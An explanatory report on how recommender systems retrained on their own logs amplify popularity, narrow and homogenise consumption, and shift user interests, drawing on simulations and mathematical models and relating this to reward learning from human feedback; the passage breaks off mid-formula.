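# Feedback loops and exposure bias in recommender systems, and what they show about learning rewards from people

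## How does a recommender come to train on data it produced itself?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a collection too large to browse and shows them to a particular person. The items may be videos, songs, news articles, products or advertisements. Amazon, Netflix, Spotify and TikTok all depend on such systems, and YouTube said in a company blog post that recommendations account for more of its viewing than channel subscriptions or search. A system's recommender policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show. An exposure occurs each time an item appears in front of a user, and the log is the stored record of exposures and what users did next.

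When YouTube began work on recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and put the top ones on a single "Trending" page for everyone, which not many people watched. Its later, personalized system compares each person's viewing with that of similar viewers, so a tennis fan may get jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. This requires an enormous number of viewing records, and once a recommender is running, a large share of those records show what people did with its own recommendations.

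Recommenders train mostly on people's responses to what earlier recommenders showed them, because engineers have little alternative. A program that learns to play a board game can generate its own training data by playing against itself. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) explain that for a recommender at YouTube, nobody has a simulation of viewers realistic enough to serve the same purpose, so the way to learn how a person responds to a video is to show it to that person.

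### One video through the cycle

A viewer who has watched several tennis matches this week opens the home page of a video site. The site holds billions of videos and must respond almost at once. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes how companies handle this by splitting the work into stages. A fast recall stage selects a set of candidates, and further stages rank and re-rank them. If a clip of an old Wimbledon final scores well, the policy might put it third on a page of perhaps a dozen videos. The videos left off the page get no exposure on this visit, including many that the viewer would have enjoyed.

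The viewer now clicks or does not, depending partly on where the clip appears on the page. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulate users who multiply their interest in an item by its rank raised to the power −0.8, which approximates the measured effect of rank on clicks. By that formula, a clip in third place has about two fifths of the pull it would have at the top, and a clip in tenth place has about a sixth.

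Suppose the viewer clicks and watches for twenty minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, turns such an event into training data. One stream carries user actions such as clicks and likes, and another carries features, the facts about user and item that the model takes as input. A program called a joiner matches actions to features, using a key unique to each request, and writes out a training example. Some actions arrive late, since a shopper may take days to buy an item, so the joiner stores the waiting features on disk. Items without a positive response can outnumber the others by orders of magnitude, so engineers train on only a sample of these negative examples and correct the live model's predictions to account for the sampling.

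Recommenders then update their models, some more often than others. Monolith sends newly trained parameters to the live model at intervals of minutes, because users' interests drift and a stale model predicts them less well. The YouTube recommender of 2019 collected its data every several hours. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer YouTube recommender, adapted from Google's Gemini language model, that trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, some recent and some historical. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes the advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system serves more than 400 million users and trains continuously on a stream of impressions, clicks, watch time and conversions such as purchases.

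On the viewer's next visit, the updated model scores the stock of videos again. The click on the Wimbledon clip has probably raised the score of similar clips, for this viewer and for people with similar habits. A video that wasn't shown has gained nothing, however good it is. When this repeats many times, items that were already popular can get a growing share of attention, an effect called popularity amplification.

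Only some of a recommender's training data comes from its own recommendations. People also reach videos through search, subscriptions and links from friends, and a large site runs several recommenders at once. Chen, Beutel and colleagues trained on feedback that other YouTube recommenders had collected under very different policies, many of them outside the team's control. "Data it produced itself" is therefore shorthand for data produced by a changing set of policies, along with some from people who found videos in other ways.

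### What a click can tell an engineer

Recommender research developed around ratings, or explicit feedback, in which users state their opinion directly, for example by giving a film four stars. Ratings are scarce. MovieLens, a public dataset that Liu and colleagues used for testing, has 25 million ratings from about 162,000 users on 62,000 films, which covers only 0.25% of the possible user-film pairs.

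Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time, that a system records without asking people for their opinions. It is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, an early paper on the subject by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, identifies the lack of evidence about what people dislike as a particular weakness. A purchase suggests that someone wanted the product, but there are many possible reasons for not buying it.

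YouTube's history shows how much depends on which behaviour a company decides to count. The company found in 2011 that clicks were misleading. A viewer looking for match highlights would click on a promising thumbnail, find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, and click on the next one, so each disappointing video counted as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the signals, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time can also mislead, because people stay up late watching things they later regret. YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so the company trained a model on the ratings it does get to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

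The standard way to turn such records into predictions is matrix factorization. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, credit the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, with showing that it beat the older method of looking up similar users or items. Each user u gets a list of numbers p_u, each item i gets a list q_i of the same length, and the prediction is their product:

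predicted liking of item i by user u = p_u · q_i

If each list has two numbers, the first might come to represent sport and the second music. A viewer with (0.9, 0.2) and a tennis clip with (0.8, 0.1) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The same viewer and a concert with (0.1, 0.9) give 0.27, so the tennis clip ranks higher. Training adjusts all the numbers until the products match the recorded responses as closely as possible, and the meanings emerge from this process without anyone assigning them.

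*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, explains that training can only reduce the average error over the user-item pairings recorded in the log, whereas an engineer wants a small average error over all possible pairings. The two averages agree, apart from chance, if the log is a random sample of all pairings, but a policy that shows people what they will probably click does not produce a random sample. Newer designs have the same problem. Instead of taking the product of two lists, PLUM generates a code for the next video piece by piece, much as a language model generates words, but it still learns to predict videos that users clicked.

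### Exposure, response and preference

A log mixes together which items the policy showed, how the user responded to them, and whether what the user wants has changed. Suppose that in January a policy shows someone 100 videos, ten of them about tennis, and the person clicks on five of the ten. In March it again shows 100 videos, but 50 are about tennis, and the person clicks on 25 of those. Tennis clicks have risen fivefold because the policy showed five times as many tennis videos. The person clicked on half of them in both months, but a chart of clicks alone would look like a growing interest in tennis.

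Suppose instead that the policy still shows ten tennis videos in March and the person now clicks on eight. The response has changed, possibly because of a preference shift, which is a change in what the person wants as distinct from what they see or click on. The policy may also have found better tennis videos or moved them up the page, or a big tournament may be on. A detailed log will show the position of each video but not what the person wants.

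*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses separate symbols for the items shown, the system's internal model, the user's interests and the user's feedback. At time t the system uses its internal model θ_t to pick the items a_t that it shows. The user has an interest μ_t(a) in each item a, which is large when the item appeals to them and negative when it repels them, and they give feedback c_t based on that interest. The feedback then updates θ. What the user sees and clicks may also change μ, so by the next visit they may want different things than they did when their clicks trained the system. The log contains a_t and c_t but not μ_t, which an analyst has to infer.

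Chaney and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their simulation, where users' preferences are fixed and recommendations change only what they consume. They suggest that real recommenders may also affect behaviour without changing underlying preferences, especially over short periods. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which interactions come from a user's true preferences and which from the recommender's influence. For example, either could lead a user to click on several tennis items in a row.

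We can't rerun a month of someone's life with a different home page to see what they would have done. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* that in causal analysis, the same person at a different time counts as a different unit, because the person's mood, the occasion or their preferences may have changed. Comparing groups of users can help, but only to learn how the groups behave.

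The rest of this report depends on distinguishing exposure, response and preference. If someone watches a narrow range of videos because the policy has stopped showing anything else, a more varied page may be enough to fix it, but it may not be enough if the person has stopped wanting anything else.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is error that arises because a log holds responses only to items that users saw. Chen, Dong and colleagues trace it to an ambiguity in implicit feedback. If a log doesn't show a user watching a video, either the video did not interest the user or the user never knew it existed. A common training shortcut treats recorded interactions as positive and all other user-video pairs as negative. A video that the policy never showed therefore enters the training data as one that the user rejected, which makes the next model less likely to show it.

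Recording impressions helps engineers distinguish items that users ignored from items they were never shown. But the record contains no responses to the items never shown, so the model still has to extrapolate for those. Testing is affected too, because engineers often judge a new recommender by how well it predicts a portion of the log held back from training. Chaney and colleagues point out that such a test favours recommenders similar to the one that was running when the log was made.

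Chen, Dong and colleagues write that exposure depends not only on the policy but also on users' own searches, their friends and communities, and the popularity of items, since popular items are easier to come across. Formal definitions of exposure bias also differ. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and colleagues (2025) call a model resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of past exposure does not affect the rankings it eventually settles on. They add that those rankings may still be wrong because of other biases.

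Exposure bias has an unrelated meaning in research on text generation, where it refers to a mismatch between training and use. A language model is trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote, but in use it continues from words it has generated itself, and early mistakes can compound.

### Learning a reward from people

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems have no formula for a good answer, so they learn one from human judgements. People choose the better of two outputs for the same request, or rate outputs one at a time. Developers then fit a reward model, which takes an output and returns a score r that predicts how highly people would rate it. For comparisons, they usually assume that a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. They fit the model by finding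 scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the AI system by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The usual method assumes that one fixed set of preferences underlies all the data. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that people's preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. A single reward function cannot represent the choice between serving the earlier Alice and the later one. Carroll and colleagues apply the same analysis to recommenders that use reinforcement learning, where the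 reward at each moment is typically the user's engagement, such as a click, and so depends on what the user is like at that moment.

Recommenders are the natural precedent for chatbots trained with RLHF because they have been learning from the behaviour of people they influence for far longer. YouTube's work on recommendation goes back to 2008, while these chatbots reached a mass public only at the end of 2022. Some of the methods are nearly the same. Much like a reward model, YouTube's model of survey answers learns from the minority of viewers who give ratings and predicts everyone else's. But the people who compare a chatbot's outputs are often paid raters rather than its regular users, and a chatbot composes each output afresh, whereas a recommender usually picks from existing items.

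## Why does retraining on its own logs favour popular items and narrow choice?

A recommender can concentrate attention on a few items even when nobody's tastes change. Its policy determines which items users can see and click, and their clicks influence what it shows next. Recommendations may also change tastes, but keeping tastes fixed is the simplest way to isolate the effect of selecting which items to show.

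### Two equally appealing videos

Suppose a site has two videos, A and B, and viewers click each one half the times they see it. So far A has 6 clicks and B has 4, by chance. The site then makes 100 more recommendations, showing one video each time.

Suppose video A has 6 clicks and video B has 4. A policy that always shows the video with more clicks will show A in all of the next 100 recommendations. A gains about 50 clicks and has about 56, while B still has 4. A now has about 93% of all clicks, although viewers like B just as much.

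A less extreme policy shows each video in proportion to its past clicks, so A gets 60 of the 100 exposures and B gets 40. On average this adds 30 clicks for A and 20 for B, bringing their totals to 36 and 24. A's lead has grown from 2 clicks to 12, but its share of clicks is still 60%.

A third policy shows each video in proportion to the square of its clicks. The squares of 6 and 4 are 36 and 16, so A gets 69 of the 100 exposures and its share of clicks rises to about 68%. If the site then retrains on the new totals and makes another 100 recommendations, A gets 81 of them and its share reaches about 74%.

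| How the policy divides the first 100 exposures | Exposures for A | A's share of all clicks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50 | 52% |
| In proportion to clicks | 60 | 60% |
| In proportion to squared clicks | 69 | 68% |
| All to the leader | 100 | 93% |

Retraining on its own logs is therefore not enough to make a recommender amplify popularity on average. The policy must also favour popular items by more than their popularity would justify in strict proportion. Suppose A has a share s of the n clicks in the log and gets a share f(s) of the next k clicks. Its new share is

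(n × s + k × f(s)) / (n + k)

This lies between s and f(s), so A's share grows only if f(s) is greater than s.

A ranked list can easily meet that condition. If a policy shows everyone the 20 items with the highest scores, nobody sees the 21st, even if its score is almost the same as the 20th item's. Personalization can reduce the effect, because people with different histories see different lists.

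The proportional policy doesn't favour the leader on average, but it can still turn early luck into a lasting difference in popularity. If it updates its counts after every click, a lucky streak for either video earns that video more exposure, and so more clicks. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. A's share averages 60% over many runs, but B ends up ahead in about a quarter of them, and in others A's share settles well above 60%.

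The same arithmetic applies to one person's interests. If A is tennis videos, B is jazz videos, and all the clicks come from one viewer, then two rounds of the squared policy reduce jazz from 40% of the viewer's clicks to 26%, although the viewer still clicks on half the jazz videos that appear. This is called narrowing, a fall over time in the variety of items that one user sees or consumes.

### The same argument with film ratings

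In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) give a version of this argument for a whole catalogue. Suppose a policy recommends items that are more popular than the average log entry by θ. If the log has D entries and users accept K recommendations, the average popularity in the log rises by K × θ / (D + K). Adding 100 entries to a log of 900 would raise the average by a tenth of θ.

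The argument assumes that θ is positive, but θ would be zero under the proportional policy. The argument also shows only that the log drifts towards popular items. The recommendations could stay the same if θ shrank as the log's average rose, so finding out whether they change requires an experiment.

Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining, using about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. They tested three recommenders. One recommends the most popular films that a user hasn't yet rated, another relies on the ratings of similar users, and the third is a kind of matrix factorization called BPR. In each round, a simulated user picks a film from the recommended list with a probability that depends only on its place in the list. The simulated users have no tastes that could change, so any changes in what they consume come from the lists.

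With all three recommenders, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. It rose most steeply with BPR, which began by recommending a relatively wide range of films and ended with a much narrower one. Mansoury and colleagues don't know why the three differ.

The mix of genres in users' profiles also drifted from its starting point. Mansoury and colleagues describe this as a change in how the system represents people's preferences, not in the preferences themselves. The drift was larger for women than for men. Men were 72% of the users and supplied 75% of the ratings, so the films that gained exposure were more often ones that men had rated. Over the rounds, women's profiles moved towards the genre mix of the male-dominated original population, while men's profiles moved slightly away from it.

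### Do users become more alike than they should?

Homogenization is an increase over time in how much different users' consumption overlaps. Some overlap is desirable, because people with the same tastes should watch many of the same things. In a 2018 simulation that much later work builds on, Chaney and colleagues therefore asked whether retraining makes users' consumption overlap more than their tastes warrant.

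Each simulated community has 100 users, and each user has a fixed utility for each item, which measures how much they would benefit from consuming it. Users can foresee about 98% of this utility, so the recommender influences them mainly through the order in which it lists items. In each round, every user consumes one item, and new items keep arriving.

Four of the six simulated recommenders resemble real ones. One ranks items by popularity, one by matching attributes (content filtering), one by what a user's friends consumed (social filtering), and one by matrix factorization. The other two are for comparison. One recommends at random, and the other is an ideal recommender that uses everyone's true utilities. Chaney and colleagues ran each recommender in two ways, training it either once, after 50 rounds, or after ten rounds and then again in each of the remaining 90.

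Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between two users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one has consumed. If two people have each watched five videos and three are the same, they have watched seven different videos between them, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. They paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, then subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations.

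After a single training, overlap between users rose slightly above the ideal level, but the excess then disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing over the rounds. Users' utility did not rise to match. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, the popularity recommender produced the most overlap of the four realistic designs. Content filtering produced the least, though still more than the ideal.

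Users who got less utility tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. This correlation doesn't prove that homogenization made them worse off. One explanation Chaney and colleagues offer is that a recommender with a compressed description of everyone's tastes represents unusual people badly, and so steers them towards what others like.

Overlap between users can also increase without a matching increase in inequality between items. If tennis fans all watched the same tennis videos and jazz fans all watched the same jazz videos, similar users would overlap heavily without a single set of hits dominating. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization made consumption more unequal across items.

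These results are averages over ten random starts of small simulated communities, so replication is valuable. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials of each recommender. Their curves don't match the originals exactly, but repeated training again homogenized users much more than a single training did. The finding is therefore unlikely to result from a programming error or the choice of random starts, though the replication shares the original's assumptions about how people choose. Chaney and colleagues also report a preliminary trial in which weighting the training data both reduced homogenization and raised utility.

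### How much depends on the recommender and the market

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. They trained eight recommenders on the early months of data, then simulated two years of consumption, retraining the recommenders at the end of each month. Each simulated user consumed as many items each day as the corresponding real person did.

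The adoption rate is how often users take an item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing for themselves. Barlacchi and colleagues ran every recommender at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference between the totals of two items picked at random, where the same item can be picked twice, divided by twice the average total. It is 0 if every item sells equally and close to 1 if one item among many gets all the sales. For videos A and B, the coefficient was 0.10 when they had 6 and 4 clicks, and 0.43 when they had 56 and 4. The maximum for two items is 0.5.

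On Amazon, more adoption generally meant more concentrated demand. The change was largest with SpectralCF, a recommender that uses broad patterns in the network of users and items. With it, the Gini coefficient of total demand rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one illustration with SpectralCF, purchases of coffee were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of every other item shown were lower, by as much as 86% for electrical outlets.

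Demand concentrated most sharply under SpectralCF, BPR and a neural network called DCN-V2. In accuracy tests before the simulation, these three had recommended between 2% and 7% of the items in the Amazon catalogue, while the other five had recommended between 39% and 71%. This fits the example of the two videos. A recommender that shows everyone much the same short list gives a few items far more than their share of exposure, and retraining then adds to that imbalance.

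Overlap between users followed the same pattern. On Amazon, the average Jaccard index more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption under those three recommenders. On Last.fm it rose by 15% at most, and it fell slightly with ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already consumed. The concentration of demand on Last.fm also changed little, and with most recommenders it was highest at intermediate adoption rates. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the effects are smaller on Last.fm because its data are sparse. Listeners spread their attention over 9,254 artists, so their histories have little in common to begin with.

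An earlier study by the same group suggests that a recommender can be accurate without concentrating demand. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated seven recommenders using only Amazon data. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular product categories, and overlap between users rose by as much as 110%. The most accurate of the seven, a neural network called NeuMF, reduced overlap by as much as a third, and total demand was about as concentrated at full adoption as with no adoption.

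### The diversity paradox

With most recommenders in the 2025 study, higher adoption spread each person's purchases more evenly but concentrated total demand. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

A recommender can increase the variety each person buys while concentrating total sales on one item. Suppose four shoppers each buy ten drinks a month. One buys only tea, one only juice, one only cocoa and one only coffee, so each drink has a quarter of the market. A recommender then suggests coffee to everyone, and the first three shoppers switch half their purchases to it. Those three now buy two kinds of drink instead of one, but coffee's share of the market has risen from 25% to 62.5%. The shoppers also have more in common, since all four now buy coffee.

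Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the benefit to individuals is an illusion produced by comparing different adoption rates at the end of a simulation. When they kept adoption fixed and followed users from month to month, the average Gini coefficient of each person's consumption rose with every recommender in both datasets, meaning that individual consumption became less even on average. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume, regardless of how much people rely on recommendations.

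The runs with zero adoption are a problem for that conclusion. No simulated user takes a recommendation in those runs, yet individual consumption still becomes less evenly spread, along a similar path. The recommender therefore can't be the whole cause of the decline in evenness.

Part of the cause is probably the rule the simulated users follow when they choose for themselves. They pick from a set of candidates made up of 40% items they have consumed most, 40% items popular with everyone, and 20% items new to them. The scoring formula also gives popularity more weight for users whose past consumption is more uneven. This rule creates its own feedback loop, in which users' habits reinforce themselves even without a recommendation algorithm.

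The measure may also contribute. An individual's Gini coefficient counts only items that the person has already consumed. Someone who has bought ten different drinks once each scores 0, and so does someone who has bought tea ten times and nothing else. A short history in which most items appear once scores close to 0, and as purchases accumulate and favourites emerge, the score tends to rise even if the person's habits haven't changed.

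Comparing users who rely on the recommender with users who don't, in the same month, isolates its effect better. In that comparison, higher adoption generally went with more even individual consumption, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. The paradox therefore still holds, at least in the simulation. But the simulated users who don't rely on the recommender follow a rule that makes them repeat their past choices, and a recommender would look worse compared with people who explore more on their own.

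More even consumption doesn't always mean that people are exploring, either. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, hardly any artists gained new listeners, so people were mostly spreading their listening differently among artists they already played. In the 2025 study, the increase in variety came from medium and heavy buyers, while the lightest 10% of buyers hardly changed.

### Recommenders built on language models

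Many newer recommenders, such as YouTube's PLUM, generate a code for each item piece by piece. In principle, this could make the policy either more or less steep.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, analyse the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models and these recommenders. A transformer assigns a weight to each past event when it predicts the next one. They show mathematically that this weighting can make exposure grow more than proportionally with an item's frequency in the data, which is the condition for popularity amplification in the two-video example. The same effect can occur within one user's history, reinforcing whatever the user has chosen most often. They also find that if users follow the recommendations and the platform retrains on the resulting logs, the range of recommendations can shrink over time, and rarely chosen items can disappear first.

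Other work traces the amplification to the generation process. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) finds that popularity bias grows at each step, with an average amplification of 246% for the most popular group of code pieces. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026) attributes poor results for rarely chosen items partly to beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step and so can discard a rare item before its code is complete. The ranking stage then puts rare items at a further disadvantage by giving them low probabilities, and fixing only one of the two stages is ineffective.

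Recommenders that write out titles instead of codes can have a similar problem. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) examines a language model that recommends news by generating headlines. A headline that seems plausible in context may be one the model memorized because it appeared often in the training log. If readers click on these headlines and the clicks enter the next log, past popularity would lead to new exposure. The study raises this loop as a possibility but did not observe it in a deployed system.

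This evidence does not show that language models amplify popularity more than older designs do. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf language models often have weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but can also amplify the bias already in the data.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, testing two recommenders that generate item codes, TIGER and OneRec, against two that score items directly, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. A language model played each shopper and chose one of five recommended products in each of 15 rounds, with retraining after every round. On office products, the final overlap between users' lists, measured by average Jaccard index, was 0.22 for SASRec, 0.14 for Mamba4Rec, 0.11 for TIGER and 0.06 for OneRec.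 The result was less clear on toys, where TIGER had the least overlap, at 0.01, but OneRec ended at 0.06, slightly above SASRec's 0.05.

The variety of categories in each user's list fell in most cases, usually faster with the older designs. Larger versions of OneRec preserved more variety than smaller ones. But the simulation periodically rewrote each shopper's preference profile to reflect recent choices, so its results mix the effects of selection with simulated changes in taste.

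A feedback loop can amplify traits other than popularity. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite Amazon product descriptions and found that recommenders often ranked the rewritten versions above the human originals. This preference grew as the recommenders retrained on simulated clicks.

The effect of a language model on popularity also depends on how the recommender uses it. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, tested three uses on data about films, books and local businesses. When a language model invented extra interactions for the training data, or wrote profiles of users and items, the recommended items were more popular than those users had actually chosen. When it recommended items directly, their popularity stayed about the same or fell slightly, but between 4% and 13% of the items did not exist. The direct recommender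 used OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, so current models may behave differently.

Park and colleagues then retrained these systems over five periods, and the bias towards popular items grew. Their main simulation assumes that users consume everything the system recommends, which they describe as a stress test, not a realistic condition. When they replaced half of the simulated choices with users' real ones, the bias generally weakened but did not disappear. The real choices also improved accuracy. On the film data, the direct recommender's recall (the share of users' real choices that it recommended) rose by 24% over the five periods, whereas it fell by as much as 6% in the stress test.

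## What happens if recommendations also change what users want?

Most of the simulations described so far hold people's tastes fixed. Other researchers have studied what happens when each recommendation also changes the user's tastes a little. For example, a user might like tennis slightly more after clicking on a tennis clip, or slightly less after scrolling past it.

In two well-known mathematical models, tastes reinforce themselves in this way and move towards extremes. In models with other assumptions about how people react, tastes may settle, cycle or return to where they began.

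### Interest that rises with every click

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user whose interest in an item is μ clicks on it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ). An interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Each exposure then changes the interest by a small step δ:

after a click: μ_{t+1} = μ_t + δ

after no click: μ_{t+1} = μ_t − δ

Suppose δ is 0.01. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and ignores the item 27% of the time, so the interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per exposure. At −1 it falls by the same amount. At 0 the two effects cancel on average, but a few clicks or non-clicks in a row can move the interest away from 0, and it then keeps drifting in that direction. At 5, the user clicks 99.3% of the time, so almost every exposure adds 0.01.

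Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They measure the distance, ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, by squaring the change in each interest, adding the squares and taking the square root. Degeneracy comes in two strengths:

weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞, with probability 1

strong degeneracy: lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞, with probability 1

Under weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given limit, but it may repeatedly fall back below it. Under strong degeneracy, the distance eventually stays above any given limit.

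Their two theorems concern a single item that the system shows again and again. Each change in interest can depend on the current interest and on chance. Theorem 1 requires some threshold m for which:

P(interest rises) > 0 whenever μ ≥ m

P(interest falls) > 0 whenever μ ≤ m

Given a technical continuity condition, lim sup |μ_t| = ∞ with probability 1, which is weak degeneracy. From any point in a bounded range, there is at least some fixed positive chance of a run of steps long enough to leave the range, so with unlimited exposures μ_t eventually leaves it.

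Theorem 2 also requires that no single change exceed some fixed size, and that the average change be greater than some ε > 0 at all sufficiently high interests and less than −ε at all sufficiently low ones. Then μ_t → ∞ or μ_t → −∞ with probability 1, which is strong degeneracy. A high interest now rises on average at each step, so each time it gets far enough from the centre, it has a better than even chance of never returning.

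### Checking the theorems against the simulation

Weak degeneracy applies even to an interest that keeps returning to neutral, so only strong degeneracy matches the ordinary idea of an interest that runs away. Suppose an interest loses a tenth of its value at each exposure and then gains or loses a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It spends 95% of its time within about 4.5 points of neutral, and tends to drift back whenever it strays. But a bell curve has no upper limit, so rare large changes will eventually carry the interest past any bound, and it therefore meets the conditions of Theorem 1.

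In the simulation, a recommender showed one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues averaged the speed of drift over 30 runs. The user's interests started between −1 and 1. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so δ was negative for about half the items. Clicking one of those items lowered the user's interest in it, as when a viewer watches one clip and has had enough.

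Jiang and colleagues state that, by Theorem 2, the interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is wrong for the items with a negative δ. If δ is −0.01, an interest of 1 falls by an average of 0.0046 per exposure, and an interest of −1 rises by the same amount. Theorem 2 requires high interests to be pushed upward, but these are pulled towards neutral. In the long run, such an interest is within about 0.2 of neutral 95% of the time. Theorem 1 still applies, but an interest that starts at neutral would need more than a hundred billion billion exposures on average to reach even 1.

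The error leaves the main finding standing, because a recommender that looks for clicks drops items whose appeal fades and keeps those whose appeal grows. With every algorithm except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. The algorithms differed in how fast interests moved away from their starting point:

| Algorithm | The five items it shows | Speed of drift |
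|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ | Fastest |
| Oracle | Those with the highest true interest | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Those that come out highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each item at random | Third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Any the user has never seen, then those whose click rate could plausibly be highest | Fourth |
| Random | Any five | Slowest |

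### Accuracy, exploration and new items

Accurate prediction speeds the drift because it directs exposures to the items that the user is most likely to click. The oracle has access to the user's true interests and shows the five items that interest the user most. The user usually clicks, which strengthens those interests further. A less accurate recommender also shows some items that the user ignores or hardly cares about. The optimal oracle causes faster drift than the ordinary one because it selects the items that change the user's interests most per exposure. The user disliked some of these items at the start, so the optimal oracle drives some interests steeply down as well as others up.

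Exploration, or showing items other than the current favourites, can speed up the drift or slow it. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the oracle's ranking and ran it for 20,000 steps. A little noise made the drift faster. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing items that happened to start near the top, even if others have a larger δ. With a little noise, those others get a few exposures, then climb to the top and stay there. More noise spread exposures over many items and slowed the drift, but even random recommendations did not stop it.

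The size of the pool had mixed effects for a similar reason. A larger pool led to faster drift under both oracles, because they had more fast-moving items to choose from, but slower drift under the other three algorithms, because they spread exposures over more items.

To rule out unlimited drift in this model, a system has to cap the number of times the user sees each item. If it shows five items per step and never shows any item more than 100 times, it needs at least five new items every 100 steps indefinitely. A pool that grows more slowly than in proportion to time cannot supply them. With such a pool, the system could still retire every item eventually by giving each one a longer run than the one before, so Jiang and colleagues are not strictly right to conclude that the user must see at least one item infinitely often. But those lengthening runs would still produce ever more extreme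 interests.

Linear growth is not sufficient, however, because the policy must also use the new items. In runs of 10,000 steps, both oracles kept driving interests outwards even when five new items arrived at every step. Thompson sampling stopped the drift at that rate of growth. When the pool grew only with the square root of time, the random recommender stopped the drift and UCB nearly did. That effect may be temporary, because by the end of those runs the pool held about 600 items with an average of 83 exposures each, and that average would keep rising in a longer run.

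### A user who is always ahead of the system

In Jiang and colleagues' model, the recommender learns nothing about other tennis clips from a click on one. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this leaves out the essence of how recommenders learn, and they study a recommender based on matrix factorization. It represents each user by a list of numbers, u, and each item by another list, x. The item's score is the dot product s = u · x, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1 / (1 + e^−s). The system keeps adjusting u, while the item lists stay fixed.

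The recommender chooses items by a rule called softmax:

probability of showing item x = e^(β × score of x) / sum of e^(β × score) over all items

The number β sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. With two items that score 1 and 0, the policy shows the higher-scoring one 62% of the time if β is 0.5 and 88% of the time if β is 2.

The user's side of the model rests on a drift function, r(s) = K × s × e^(−s²), where K is about 2.33 and keeps the result between −1 and 1. The function is zero for an item with a score of 0, peaks at a score of about 0.7 and fades for higher scores, on the reasoning that someone with a firm opinion is unlikely to change it much. The user's true probability of liking an item then differs from the prediction by

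true probability − predicted probability = γ × α × r(s)

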